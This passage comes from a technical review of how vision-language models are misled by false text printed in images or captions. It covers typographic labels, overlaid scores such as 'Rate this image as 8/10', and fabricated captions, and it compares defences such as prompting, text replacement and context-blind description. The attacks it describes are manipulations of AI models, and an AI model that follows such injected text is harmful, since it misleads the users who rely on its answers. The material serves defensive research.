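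More answers changed than the net differences show, because corrections and new errors partly cancelled out. Lu and colleagues report a harm rate, the share of correct answers on attacked images that become wrong once the defence is on. For LLaVA-OneVision it was 13.0%. The model had 43.8% right to begin with, so nearly 6 answers in every 100 went from right to wrong, and about 8 must have gone the other way to produce a net gain of 2.4 points. For GPT-4.1-mini, about 5 in 100 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between two runs of a model.

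InternVL3.5's gains also show that looking at the label first doesn't have to be harmful. In the invented example, recording the label cut accuracy to 20%, but a model that records it as suspicious text may do much better. A plain "think step by step" prompt contains no warning about suspicious text, so it may not produce the same gains.

### Prompting compared with removing the text

QuISE finds text in the image that could influence the answer and replaces it with words unrelated to the question or the picture. It does this twice, with different words, to produce two edited images. If the model gives the same answer to both, QuISE accepts that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image.

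On the self-generated attacks, this brought the four models to 63.7%, 54.2%, 39.2% and 76.7%, in the order of the table. The same models could answer correctly once the misleading words were gone, so many of the errors that remained after prompting were avoidable. Across all the items, the prompt corrected 19 to 29% of the errors that the attacks had caused, depending on the model, and QuISE corrected 68 to 75%.

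A preliminary experiment on 600 attacked images suggests why prompting lags so far behind. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the false text raised average accuracy from 57.08% to 64.64%. Changing or removing the text's meaning raised accuracy to 86.57%, close to the 88.92% on clean images. A prompt leaves that meaning in place, and a reasoning chain that mentions the false label repeats it.

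Because QuISE replaces text, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score to about 80% of the original on questions that require reading a sign or a package. It would be a poor choice for the medicine bottle, where a prompt at least leaves the label available.

Another option is to reduce the written label's influence inside the vision encoder. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* identifies attention heads that focus on written words and switches them off. A related intervention on such heads in CLIP alone raised accuracy on images with written labels by 8 to 36 points. Switching heads off in seven complete vision-language models raised average accuracy by only 0.01 to 1.73 points on RIO-Bench, a set of questions about images containing misleading text.

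That paper didn't test prompting, so it can't show which approach works better. InternVL3.5-8B appears in both papers and gained 0.23 points from the change to its encoder and about 12 from the prompt, but the two papers used different questions. The small gains from changing the encoder in complete models may mean that much of the conflict is resolved in the language model, where a prompt could still affect the outcome. They may equally mean that the method identifies the wrong heads in these encoders.

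### A plain request to reason about a false score

*Don't Look at the Numbers* (Shalankin, 2026) comes closest to testing an ordinary step-by-step prompt on rendered text, although the text contains a number instead of a false name. The study concerns anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Shalankin overlaid 700 street photographs from 14 cities with the sentence "Rate this image as X/10", making a version of each photograph with X set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Six small open models then scored the resulting 4,200 images.

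The direct prompt asked for a visual appeal score from 0 to 10. The other prompt began "First, analyze the image step by step" and then asked for a score. No score is correct, so influence is measured by how far the overlay moves a model's rating.

All six models' scores followed the overlaid number to some degree. The number accounted for 77% of the variation in scores for Qwen3-VL-8B, the most susceptible model, and 18% for Gemma-4-E4B, the least susceptible. With the direct prompt, Qwen3-VL-8B gave the overlaid number as its score on every image when that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. An overlaid 0 lowered its average score by 3.99 points compared with the clean photographs, and an 8 raised it by 3.37.

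The abstract overstates the contrast in claiming that the overlaid numbers had 2.5 times the effect of severe image damage. The ratio compares an average shift of 2.09 points from the numbers with 0.85 points from damage, but the second figure apparently averages mild and severe damage. The heaviest blur alone shifted scores by 2.15 points, about as much as the numbers did.

Shalankin concludes that step-by-step reasoning makes the scores more stable but doesn't remove the number's influence. The evidence for stability is separate from the evidence for influence and doesn't involve conflicting text, since it comes from photographs with no overlay, scored under two experimental configurations. The average score differed between the configurations by 0.70 points with the direct prompt and by 0.03 with the step-by-step prompt (4.90 against 4.93), though similar averages don't show that each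 photograph kept its score.

Only three of the six models were tested with both prompts to measure how overlaid numbers affected scores. The shift was statistically significant for every combination of model, prompt and number, so the effect persisted with step-by-step reasoning. But with 700 photographs per combination, even a small shift would be significant. The paper reports that scores remained substantially correlated with the overlaid numbers under both prompts, but it does not give average shifts for the two prompts side by side.

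A correlation can stay high even when the text has less effect on a model's answers. Among the six models, one shifted by 2.24 points on average with a correlation of 0.53, and another shifted by only 1.36 points with a correlation of 0.77. The published figures don't show whether reasoning halved the text's effect, left it unchanged or increased it.

The two prompts also differ in more than the request to reason. As printed, the step-by-step version omits the words "visual appeal", which appear in the direct version, so it doesn't specify what the score should measure. That may make "Rate this image as 8/10" look like the missing part of the question.

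The overlay "Rate this image as 8/10" is a request, unlike the claim "This is an iPod", so a model that answers 8 may be following an instruction. Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models. "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect, even though it contains no request, and made Qwen3-VL-4B copy an 8 every time. "Another person rated this X/10" was generally the weakest. A bare "X/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

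Obedience therefore can't explain the whole effect. Models also seem to treat the number as information about the picture. But the paper doesn't break down the results for these wordings by prompt. Step-by-step reasoning might help a model notice that a request came from the photograph and not from the user, without helping it reject a false claim.

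## Describing the image before answering

Asking a model to describe the image first looks like a simple remedy for the apple, because the model then has to write about the fruit before it names anything. But "describe, then answer" can mean three different procedures, which differ in what the model has in front of it while it writes the description. Let I be the image, q the question, T the conflicting text, D the description, A the answer and M a call to the model:

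$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one reply:}\quad & (D, A) = M(I, q, T)\\
\text{two calls:}\quad & D = M(I, q, T), \qquad A = M(D, q, T)\\
\text{context-blind:}\quad & D = M(I, q), \qquad\;\;\;\, A = M(D, q, T)
\end{aligned}
$$

When the model describes the image and answers in one reply, it has the text in its input throughout. Splitting the work into two calls delays the answer, but the model still reads the text before it describes the image. If the text leads it to write "a white iPod", the second call receives those words as an observation. Zhang's experiments suggest that models seldom retract their own false statements, and a second call that doesn't receive the image can't check the description against it.

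Only the context-blind description keeps T out of D, because the model can't repeat a claim it hasn't received. The description can still be wrong, because the model may misrecognise the object, describe what is typical rather than what is shown, or repeat a false premise from the question ("Which iPod is this?").

A context-blind description is easy to get when the text accompanies the image as a caption. The software that builds the prompt leaves the caption out of the first call, where the model describes the image, and adds it to the second, where the model answers. This method can't remove text rendered in the image, because that text is part of I, so a model that describes the apple photograph with no caption in its prompt still receives the note.

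### Covering the words

The nearest equivalent for rendered text is to mask or remove the words before the model describes the image. This can work well. In SCAM's clean photographs, where a patch covers the handwriting, the models recognised nearly all the objects. But the researchers knew where each note was, whereas an automatic system has to find the text and decide how much of it to cover.

Lu and colleagues tried five ways of changing what the false text means. They deleted it, painted over it with the background colour, replaced it with meaningless characters, swapped some letters for symbols, or replaced it with a vaguer word ("object" for "pen"). The 86.57% accuracy they report is an average over all five. They chose replacement over deletion for QuISE because removing a region can destroy visual evidence near it. For instance, cutting out a word written across the skin of an apple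 also removes some of the apple.

They also tested which words are safe to leave in a picture, using 1,810 images and two models. For the question "What object is this?" about the apple, a replacement word could suit both the question and the picture ("fruit"), only the question ("stapler"), only the picture ("red"), or neither ("Tuesday"). Accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher with words that suited both than with words that suited only the question, but suiting the picture made little difference for words that didn't suit the question. So a mask mainly has to cover text that could serve as an answer. If the question is about the colour of a car, much of the writing in a street scene can stay visible. Less can stay visible for "What object is this?", since almost any noun could be an answer.

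A close counterpart to the context-blind procedure would mask the words in the image, have the model describe what remains, and then give a second call both the description and a transcript of the masked words. QuISE already produces an image without the text, but uses it only to choose replacement words.

Another approach changes what the vision encoder extracts from the image without changing the image itself. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image and extracts mainly object information or mainly text information, depending on the instruction. Telling the encoder to ignore text made it more accurate on photographs with a misleading text sticker from ImageNet, a standard object-recognition dataset. Older methods for CLIP make a lasting change instead. *Dyslexify*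 lists fine-tuning, a learned projection and a learned prefix among them. An encoder that follows instructions could in principle supply the object for the description and the label for the final decision.

That matters because masking lowers accuracy when the text is the better evidence. If the label on a medicine bottle is painted over, a model can describe only a brown bottle with white pills. QuISE falls back on the original image partly to handle such questions, but it still lost accuracy on them. For text that accompanies the image, Basavaraj and Chandel's rule of preferring the answer from the image alone also lowered accuracy when the document was right and the image was blurred.

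### Descriptions written with the label in view

Without masking, the model has to describe an image that still contains the false label. Cheng and colleagues provided early evidence on this approach. One of their prompts, mentioned earlier, directs the model to colours, shapes and composition but requires an option letter immediately. Three others ask for a description to answer the question, a detailed visual description, or a detailed description focused on those same aspects. The longest also asks the model to look again for anything its first description missed. Because the label stays visible throughout, none of these descriptions is context-blind.

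The table gives accuracy on clean images and on the same images with a wrong answer printed on them, averaged over objects, colours, counting and everyday knowledge.

| Prompt | LLaVA-1.5, clean / labelled, % | LLaVA-1.6 13B, clean / labelled, % | InstructBLIP, clean / labelled, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the letter | 87.3 / 45.2 | 86.9 / 54.0 | 88.0 / 60.9 |
| Focus on visual aspects, answer with the letter | 88.6 / 57.0 | 89.2 / 56.8 | 87.9 / 61.6 |
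| Describe the image | 93.4 / 69.3 | 94.2 / 75.6 | 84.6 / 69.6 |
| Describe it in detail | 93.5 / 72.2 | 93.5 / 77.4 | – |
| Describe its visual aspects in detail | 92.8 / 73.1 | 93.0 / 80.2 | – |
| The same, then look again | 92.3 / 74.0 | 92.6 / 81.2 | 87.6 / 74.6 |

(For InstructBLIP, the paper reports one description prompt without specifying which of the three wordings it used.)

With the longest prompt, the drop caused by the false label shrank from 42 points to 18 for LLaVA-1.5, from 33 to 11 for LLaVA-1.6, and from 27 to 13 for InstructBLIP. The simplest request for a description produced most of the improvement, and more detailed prompts added only a few points.

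Without any written description, the instruction to focus on visual aspects produced two fifths of the improvement in LLaVA-1.5, but about a tenth in LLaVA-1.6 and about a twentieth in InstructBLIP. In the latter two models, writing the description seems to account for nearly all of the improvement.

An explicit warning about the text helped only when the prompt also asked for a description. When Cheng and colleagues added the words "unaffected by typographic texts" to LLaVA-1.5's prompts, accuracy on labelled images went from 57.0% to 57.1% with the direct-answer prompt and from 74.0% to 78.1% with the longest prompt. Perhaps the model can follow the warning more easily when it describes the object separately from the word.

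The benefit was largest on questions about what an object is, as in the apple example. InstructBLIP's accuracy on labelled objects rose from 66.4% with the direct prompt to 87.2% with a description and 89.2% with a second look, while its accuracy on clean objects stayed near 98%. On colour questions, the description cut the gap between clean and falsely labelled images from 27.3 to 16.6 points, but almost entirely by lowering accuracy on clean images from 86.8% to 76.9%. Accuracy with the false label rose by less than a point, so the smaller gap reflects little improvement.

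Switching to a better model can raise accuracy as much as improving the prompt. The 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 got 80.7% right on labelled images when it answered directly, about the same as the 13-billion version with the longest description prompt. Judging by Lu and colleagues' tests, newer models also seem to gain less from prompting. However, the prompt in those tests asked about suspicious text, and asking the model to describe the object might work better.

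### Six models and a false caption

The most detailed comparison of describe-first procedures, Lai and Huang's *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, pairs images with text. It uses 499 images from WHOOPS!, a collection of computer-generated scenes that defy common sense, such as a bowl of soup with a fork in it. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, a reference answer that matches the image, and a one-sentence caption describing the ordinary scene instead. For an image of someone putting salt in coffee, the caption mentions sugar.

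The researchers queried six models in April and May 2026 under seven conditions. One condition used the image only. With joint input, the model also received the caption and an instruction to prioritise the image if the two conflicted. In the step-by-step prompt, the researchers asked the model to compare the two sources and prioritise the image. In an "image first" prompt, they warned it that the caption might be wrong and asked for a direct answer about this specific image.

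The other three conditions involve a separate description. In the first call of the context-blind procedure, the model describes the image with the question in mind and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. Lai and Huang scored this description as an answer in one condition. In another, they passed it to a second call, the arbiter, along with the question and the caption but not the image. They prompted the arbiter to trust a description with confidence above 0.7, and to fall back on the caption only if confidence was below 0.4 or the model reported that the evidence wasn't visible. In the third condition, the model had the caption while it wrote the description, and an arbiter followed as before.

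A GPT-4o-mini judge gave each answer one point, half a point, or zero, with half a point for a refusal or expression of uncertainty. All figures are percentages of the maximum score. The models did not receive the false caption in the image-only condition or when their context-blind description was scored as the answer.

| Model | Image only | Joint input | Image first | Step by step | Context-blind description alone | Context-blind description, then arbiter | Description with caption, then arbiter |
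|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3 | 7.9 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 49.7 | 84.2 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3 | 66.7 | 80.8 | 46.2 | 54.9 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 35.7 | 41.7 | 62.3 | 55.1 | 35.9 | 80.0 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | 52.3 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 39.7 | 79.9 | 71.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1 | 49.3 | 68.3 | 39.5 | 32.5 | 58.8 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 56.2 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 55.5 | 48.3 | 68.0 | 64.5 |

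The context-blind description with an arbiter was the best condition for four of the six models, and for GPT-5.1 it beat joint input by 76 points. Of the other two models, Qwen3-VL Instruct scored 9.8 points lower in this condition than with joint input. Kimi-K2.5 scored 5.2 points lower than when it saw the caption while describing the image, and 9.5 points lower than with the "image first" prompt.

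Kimi-K2.5 also followed the false caption more often under isolation (29.1% of cases) than with joint input (23.0%). Its description of an ancient warrior holding an electric guitar mentioned the guitar but added the swords, spears and shields that such figures usually carry, which may help explain the difference. Qwen3-VL Instruct's descriptions sometimes lost the detail that the question needed. It described burlap as "thick, reddish-brown fur" and reported no tool where the reference answer was a screwdriver. An arbiter without access to the image can't recover details missing from the description.

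For GPT-5.1 alone, Lai and Huang also tested several simpler procedures:

| Procedure for GPT-5.1 | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Joint input | 7.9 |
| Describe in one call, answer in another | 11.8 |
| Describe and answer in one reply | 24.5 |
| Draft an answer, then check it against the image | 43.9 |
| Step-by-step comparison | 48.1 |
| Warning that the caption may be fabricated | 48.5 |
| Instruction to ignore a conflicting caption | 57.3 |
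| List the visual evidence and the caption's claims separately, then answer | 73.5 |
| Context-blind description, then arbiter | 84.2 |

An ordinary description of the image helped little, whether the model wrote it in the same reply as the answer or in a separate call. Listing the contents of the image and the caption separately helped far more, even though the model could see the caption throughout.

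### How much the blindness contributes

The rise from 11.8% to 84.2% may not be due to hiding the caption, because the two procedures also give different instructions for the final answer. In the ordinary two-call version, the second prompt instructs the model to use its "best judgment" if the sources conflict. The arbiter's prompt specifies which source to trust and requests the truth about this particular image "rather than what is typical". The paper calls the two-call version a test without isolation but doesn't include its first prompt, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.1 had the caption when it described the image. If it didn't, the 11.8% also came from a description written without the caption, and the arbiter's instructions account for the whole difference.

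The last two columns of the six-model table allow a closer comparison, because both procedures end with the same arbiter. Hiding the caption while the model described the image raised GPT-5.1's score by 20.5 points, Claude's by 8.2 and the scores of Gemini and the two Qwen models by 3 to 5, but lowered Kimi's by 5.2. Even these gains may overstate the effect of hiding the caption, because the prompt that includes the caption also encourages the model to rely on it, with a statement that the text "may contain important information about the image" and a suggestion to use it to identify objects.

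The questions cause a larger problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them to be answerable from common sense, and many are about what is usual. One is "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?" The reference answer is "fork", because the image shows a fork. A model that answers "spoon" has answered the question as written but gets no credit from the judge. This resembles the ambiguity in Teker and colleagues' question about the colour of a word, but here the literal reading gives the answer that is marked wrong.

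This probably explains much of the low scores with the image only, which range from 8.6% for Claude to 56.3% for Gemini. Lai and Huang take these scores as confirmation that the images conflict with the models' expectations. But Claude is very unlikely to have failed to recognise more than 90% of the scenes, since it scores 71.3% when a prompt tells it to answer about the specific image, even with a false caption added. The same explanation accounts for the odd result that five of the six models did better with a false caption than with none. The joint prompt tells the model to prioritise the image, while the image-only prompt gives no such hint about how to read the question.

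The results with other captions point the same way. Lai and Huang repeated the comparison with a true caption and with one about something unrelated, and report how much the context-blind procedure gained over joint input:

| Model | False caption, points | True caption, points | Unrelated caption, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +76.3 | +61.5 | +49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +19.7 | +38.1 | +13.6 |
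| Qwen3-VL Thinking | +38.3 | +54.5 | +20.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +27.6 | +38.4 | +33.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +9.5 | +17.2 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | −9.8 | +8.4 | −11.2 |

Most of the improvement must come from something other than shielding the description from false text, most likely from an arbiter prompt that settles what the question means. If shielding were the main cause, the procedure would help most when the caption is false, but only GPT-5.1 fits that pattern. The other five models gained more when the caption was true. Even GPT-5.1, which gained 76 points with a false caption, gained about 50 with an unrelated one.

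The label-following rate should be read with the same caution, because the false captions always support the common-sense answer, which GPT-5.1 would often give anyway. The model repeated the false claim in 92.0% of cases with joint input and in 8.4% with the context-blind procedure. But its accuracy was only 26.3% with no caption, so the caption lowered the score by at most 18 points.

For a question about an ordinary apple, the study's control images are a better guide. These are 499 ImageNet photographs of everyday things, where the image and common sense agree and a false caption contradicts both. GPT-5.1 scored 64.0% on them with no caption and 39.1% with a false one. The ordinary two-call description, which had barely helped on the strange images, raised the score to 55.3%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. Describing an ordinary object in a separate call may thus be much more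 useful than the 11.8% suggests.

The caption's wording also mattered. Lai and Huang had Gemini rewrite the false captions as shorter statements and as hedged ones, such as "The scene resembles a woman holding balloons". On the ordinary photographs, the hedged captions left GPT-5.1's score unchanged at 64.1%, and the shorter ones lowered it only to 62.5%. The original captions were longer, and two thirds were worded as claims about the image itself. Because the three versions differ in several ways, it is unclear whether the detail or the assertive wording of the original captions lowered the score.

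### New captions for the same images

Lai and Huang then checked how far their results depended on the captions Gemini wrote. They had GPT-4o regenerate the text for 100 of the strange images and tested four models again. GPT-5.1 now scored 68.0% with joint input, compared with 7.9% on the full set. The context-blind procedure scored 85.0%, almost the same as before, but the plain "image first" prompt reached 84.0%. The procedure's advantage over that prompt fell from 34 points to one.

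The other three models scored highest with joint input. Gemini scored 89.0% with it and 85.0% with the context-blind procedure, Qwen3-VL Instruct scored 84.0% and 68.0%, and Kimi scored 88.0% and 72.0%.

The captions may not be the only thing that changed. Scores for the context-blind description alone also rose, from 49.7% to 61.0% for GPT-5.1 and from 32.5% to 59.0% for Kimi. New captions can't explain this, because the model never receives a caption in that condition. Either the 100 images are easier than the rest or the questions changed too. The paper states only that the images and reference answers stayed the same. With true captions, GPT-5.1's score for joint input rose from 17.8% to 93.0%, which would make sense if the new questions no longer asked what is typical. The 7.9% describes one set of questions and captions, so it shouldn't be quoted as the rate at which GPT-5.1 resists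 false text.

The judge probably didn't cause these problems, since one author checked 719 of its decisions and accepted all but one. But that audit tested whether the judge had applied the reference answers correctly, not whether "fork" was a fair answer to require.

Choosing between the two procedures case by case would be better than using either one throughout, if there were a good way to choose. Across five models and all caption types, joint input averaged 55.8% accuracy and the context-blind procedure 75.3%. Picking whichever was right in each case would have given 82.2%, but the simple selection rule that Lai and Huang tried reached only 71.3%. In a simulation with Claude's answers, switching to joint input when the model's confidence in its description fell below a threshold made no difference for any threshold up to 0.85, because nearly all the confidence ratings were high.

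The context-blind procedure takes about one and a half times as long as joint input. The extra time is worthwhile for a model like GPT-5.1 with captions like Gemini's. For most of the models in the study, it is sensible to first try adding a single sentence that tells the model to answer about this specific image and that the caption may be wrong.

### Planning before looking

Some methods with similar names divide the reasoning differently. In *Thinking Before Looking*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) first gave the model only the question and had it list what to look for. In a second call, the model received the image and the list, but not the question, and recorded what it found. In the third, it received the image, the question and its findings, with a prompt to reconsider them before answering. Planning without the image is meant to keep the model from giving a standard answer before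 examining the image closely, which can happen when the image resembles a famous example, such as an optical illusion.

On five tests, this raised the average accuracy of four models from OpenAI and Google by 4 to 5 points, compared with 1 to 3 points for a prompt to think step by step. The largest improvement was on MMVP, a set of image pairs that CLIP encoders confuse, where Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 55.3%. (The paper reports this as a 31.74% improvement, relative to the starting score.) Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse on MathVista, where questions such as "Is RO greater than 0?" give the model little to plan with until it has seen the figure. Plans from text-only models worked about as well as plans from models that can process images.

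None of these tests focused on misleading text, and the method does not directly protect against it. For the apple, a plan might say to check the shape, the surface and any stem, which would help the model record the fruit. But the model still sees the note when it carries out the plan, and a plan that includes "read any visible writing" would direct the model to it. Zheng and colleagues' order, in which the model plans before it sees the image, could be harmful when the prompt contains a false caption. If the software treats the caption as part of the question, the model writes its plan with the caption but without the image, which is the opposite of a context-blind description.

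### Training a model to write useful descriptions

All these procedures rely on the descriptions a model already writes. In *Seeing with You*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained one model in two roles to write better descriptions. As observer, the model receives the image and the question and writes a caption containing the relevant evidence. As solver, it answers the question from that caption. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. The solver's reward depends mostly on whether its answers are correct. The observer's reward for a caption is the share of the solver's answers that are correct, or zero if a separate checker finds that the caption reveals the answer.

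The solver doesn't receive the image for the first 40 of 200 training steps. When Miao and colleagues skipped this stage, the average score on eight reasoning tests was 47.16%, compared with 49.63% for the full method and 42.45% for the untrained model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They attribute the lower score to the solver ignoring the caption when it can work from the image. More generally, a model prompted to describe an image before answering may not use its description.

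The separate reward for captions improved perception in particular. On WeMath, a set of illustrated maths problems, the full method reduced perception errors by 39.2%. Standard reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer, reduced them by 7.6%.

However, none of the eight tests contains misleading text, and the training problems are mostly diagrams and charts, where copying the labels is useful. An observer trained this way may become more inclined to transcribe the note on the apple. The rule against giving away the answer is also poorly suited to identifying objects. In a maths problem, the observer can describe the evidence without stating the answer. But when the question is "What object is this?", a caption that says "an apple" would break the rule and earn no reward, so the observer would have to describe something round and red with a stem and leave the solver to name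 it.

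## What happens as the reasoning gets longer

A longer chain could plausibly help or hurt with the labelled apple. It could help because each step is another chance to go back to the image. A model that has written "the note says iPod" can still add that the object has a stem and no screen. It could hurt because each step also adds to the model's own text, which later steps build on. If an early sentence treats the label as correct, the rest of the chain may build on that error without returning to the image.

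Accuracy on conflict trials should rise with length under the first argument and fall under the second. People who expect a fall often point to the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The image's share of attention does shrink as the chain grows, as several studies report, but this would happen even in a model with no preference for text.

### How a longer chain dilutes the image

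Suppose that an image takes up m = 1,000 tokens and the chain t tokens, ignoring the question for simplicity. If the model spread its attention evenly, the image's share would be

$$\text{uniform share} = \frac{m}{m+t}$$

An image of about 1,000 tokens makes up 83% of the context when the reasoning chain is 200 tokens long and 20% when the chain is 4,000 tokens long. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so each new token leaves less weight for the others.

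A measured share therefore means little until someone compares it with this uniform baseline, and even the comparison can mislead. If each text token gets k times as much attention as an image token, the image's share is m/(m + kt). Here is the invented case of k = 2:

| Chain tokens | Uniform share | Share with k = 2 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 71% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 33% | 0.67 |
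| 4,000 | 20% | 11% | 0.56 |

The ratio in the last column falls even though the preference for text never changes. Comparing odds avoids this problem, because the image's odds, share/(1 − share), are exactly half the uniform odds in every row.

Models seem to prefer text. *Look on Demand* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports attention scores from Qwen3-VL-8B as it began its answers to science questions. Text tokens had higher scores than image tokens in every layer, about 2.5 times as high on average. But these are raw scores, which the model later converts into weights. Adding the same constant to every score would change the ratio but not the weights, so the figure doesn't mean that text gets 2.5 times the attention.

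A small share of attention also does not show that the image has little influence, because a model that attends to its own words "a round red object with a stem" is using the image indirectly. To establish cause, researchers have to change something and check whether the answer changes. Zhang did this with mirrored photographs in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, and the answers hardly changed, even after short chains of reasoning.

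### Making chains longer on purpose

Models tend to write more when a question is hard, so low accuracy on long chains may only reflect hard questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, dealt with this by controlling the length themselves, in three ways. They capped the number of tokens, or they paused the model partway and added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They also averaged a model's internal states over long chains and over short ones, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was writing:

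$$S' = S + \alpha \,(S_{\text{long}} - S_{\text{short}}), \qquad -0.15 \le \alpha \le 0.15$$

Positive values of α lengthen the chain and negative ones shorten it.

With all three methods, accuracy typically rose as the reasoning got longer, then fell. Longer chains helped with maths problems, while accuracy on questions about what an image shows peaked at short or moderate lengths. An empty chain lowered accuracy on both kinds of question. These results give some support to both arguments, since a little reasoning helped with perception and more of it undid the gain.

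Dilution is unlikely to explain the fall. The published perception curves cover chains of up to 300 tokens, and with a chain that long, an image of 1,000 tokens would still make up 77% of the context. For their steering method, Liu and colleagues took the long and short chains from the test questions, so the difference between them may reflect hesitation or difficulty as well as length. Adding that difference could both lower a model's confidence and lengthen its reasoning.

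To summarise a model's behaviour across lengths, they devised a measure called RH-AUC. At each length, they record accuracy on reasoning questions, R, and on perception questions, H. They rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the pairs by R, and take the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_{i} \left(R_{i+1} - R_i\right)\frac{H_{i+1} + H_i}{2}$$

A value near 1 means perception stays near its best while reasoning improves. Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. Ocean-R1-7B scored highest and also wrote the shortest chains, averaging 90 tokens on perception questions. ThinkLite-VL-7B got slightly more of those questions right (63.3% against 62.3%) but scored only 0.52.

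The rescaling makes these scores hard to interpret. If Liu and colleagues rescaled each model separately, a drop in perception from 62% to 60% counts the same as a drop from 62% to 30%. The plain accuracies from a separate comparison are easier to use. Eight reasoning models did worse across five perception tests than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were trained from. Models trained only by reinforcement learning lost less accuracy than those first trained to imitate worked solutions. All of these results come from one family of models from 2025, tested on ordinary questions without false labels.

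### Where false statements enter the chain

A chain's length alone gives little indication of where its errors are, because an accurate sentence can follow a wrong one. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) looked for hallucinations, meaning statements about things that aren't in the image. They worked mainly with R1-Onevision-7B, an open reasoning model, and divided its chains into segments. Some segments were associative, meaning the model moved from what it saw to a related idea. Given the apple, an associative step might be "Apple makes iPods, so this could be an advertisement".

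Associative segments had about five times the hallucination rate of ordinary ones. If that ratio holds generally, two associative steps add about as much false content as ten ordinary ones, so a long chain that keeps describing the fruit may be safer than a short one that speculates about the note. But the ratio may be inflated. GPT-5 labelled the segments and three annotators checked its labels, and both could easily mistake a sentence for an association just because it describes something absent from the picture.

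Answers also had more hallucinations when their chains did, with a correlation above 0.96. When the model wrote its answer, less than 4% of its attention went to the image, counting only image and chain tokens. Ma and colleagues don't report what the image's share would be if attention were spread evenly over those tokens. It would be 4% only if the chain had 24 times as many tokens as the image, or 24,000 tokens for an image of 1,000. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the same model's chains averaged 163 tokens on perception questions and 457 on reasoning questions. The model therefore attended disproportionately to the chain. This doesn't prove that the chain caused the false answers, because a model that misperceives an image could make the same mistake in both the chain and the answer.

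Their remedy suits a misremembered object better than a false label. For each word the model might write next, it measures how the word's probability is spread over the image tokens, and gives a higher score the more widely it is spread. In steps that look associative, the method makes high-scoring words less likely, which cut one measure of hallucination by 30%. But in the photograph of the apple, the probability of "iPod" is concentrated on the note, so the method might leave the false label's probability unchanged or even raise it.

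### Distractors in the prompt and distractors in the picture

Liu and Ma both studied models that misdescribed images with nothing misleading in them. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added misleading material and examined how the reasoning chain changed. They used photographs from nine categories, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and maths problems with diagrams. They added one to four distractors to these, which could be extra objects in the picture, text drawn in the picture or, for the maths problems, irrelevant sentences in the prompt. Four open thinking models answered each question five times. Bae and colleagues then ranked the five answers by length to compare longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

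Extra objects lowered accuracy at every length, but they didn't make the reasoning chains much longer. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking labelled a ray as a fish, but with a tyre next to the ray, it wrote that the tyre was more prominent and answered "vehicle". Irrelevant sentences in the prompt made the chains longer, and much of the loss in accuracy came with the extra length.

On the maths problems, counts of how often the same model's chains mentioned the distractors show the contrast:

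| Distractors | Chains that mention one, % | Mentions per chain | Share of words in those sentences, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in the picture | 24.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Four objects in the picture | 25.6 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| One sentence in the prompt | 94.6 | 48.6 | 22.8 |
| Four sentences in the prompt | 97.3 | 105.6 | 35.7 |

The model repeatedly restated and returned to the irrelevant sentences but mostly did not mention the extra shapes. Increasing the number of irrelevant sentences from one to four lengthened the average chain from 2,558 words to 3,181. Of the added words, 89% were in sentences that mentioned a distractor, and 41% were in the phrases that referred to it.

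Bae and colleagues suggest that a sentence in the prompt is already in the form the model reasons in, so the model can copy it into the reasoning chain and use it in later steps. The model seems to read the image only once, so an extra object in the image changes what the model extracts but doesn't give it more to discuss.

Their attention figures fit this account and show why the baseline matters. Adding one shape doubled the image's share of attention, from 0.96% to 2.04%. But fitting it in also enlarged the picture, which raised the uniform share from 8.8% to 13.3%, so most of the increase came from the extra image tokens. In both cases, the image got less than a sixth of its uniform share.

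They also tested whether the chain causally affects the answer. After the model had finished its chain, they blocked the answer from attending to the words that described distractors, and accuracy rose. When they blocked attention to the words that described the target, accuracy fell. The answer therefore depends partly on the chain's content. But the test blocks only direct attention, and other tokens in the chain may already contain information from the blocked words.

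The share of the reasoning chain that was about distractors predicted accuracy much better than the chain's length did. In photographs with conflicting objects, Qwen's accuracy was above 97% when fewer than a fifth of the features it listed belonged to distractors, and near zero when more than half did.

### Which of the two a label resembles

A label such as "iPod" in a photograph is language, but it reaches the model as pixels, like the rest of the image. Bae and colleagues tested this case by printing the names of wrong categories on photographs. In such a conflict trial, a picture of a dog might carry the word "bird", with "Bird" among the possible answers.

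Like extra objects, the printed names lowered accuracy without making the chains much longer, and the pattern was similar in all four models. The effect was weaker on the photographs than on the maths problems, where the text consisted of handwritten expressions drawn beside the diagram. Bae and colleagues present these results as curves and don't report a label-following rate, so it is unclear how many of the wrong answers repeated the printed name.

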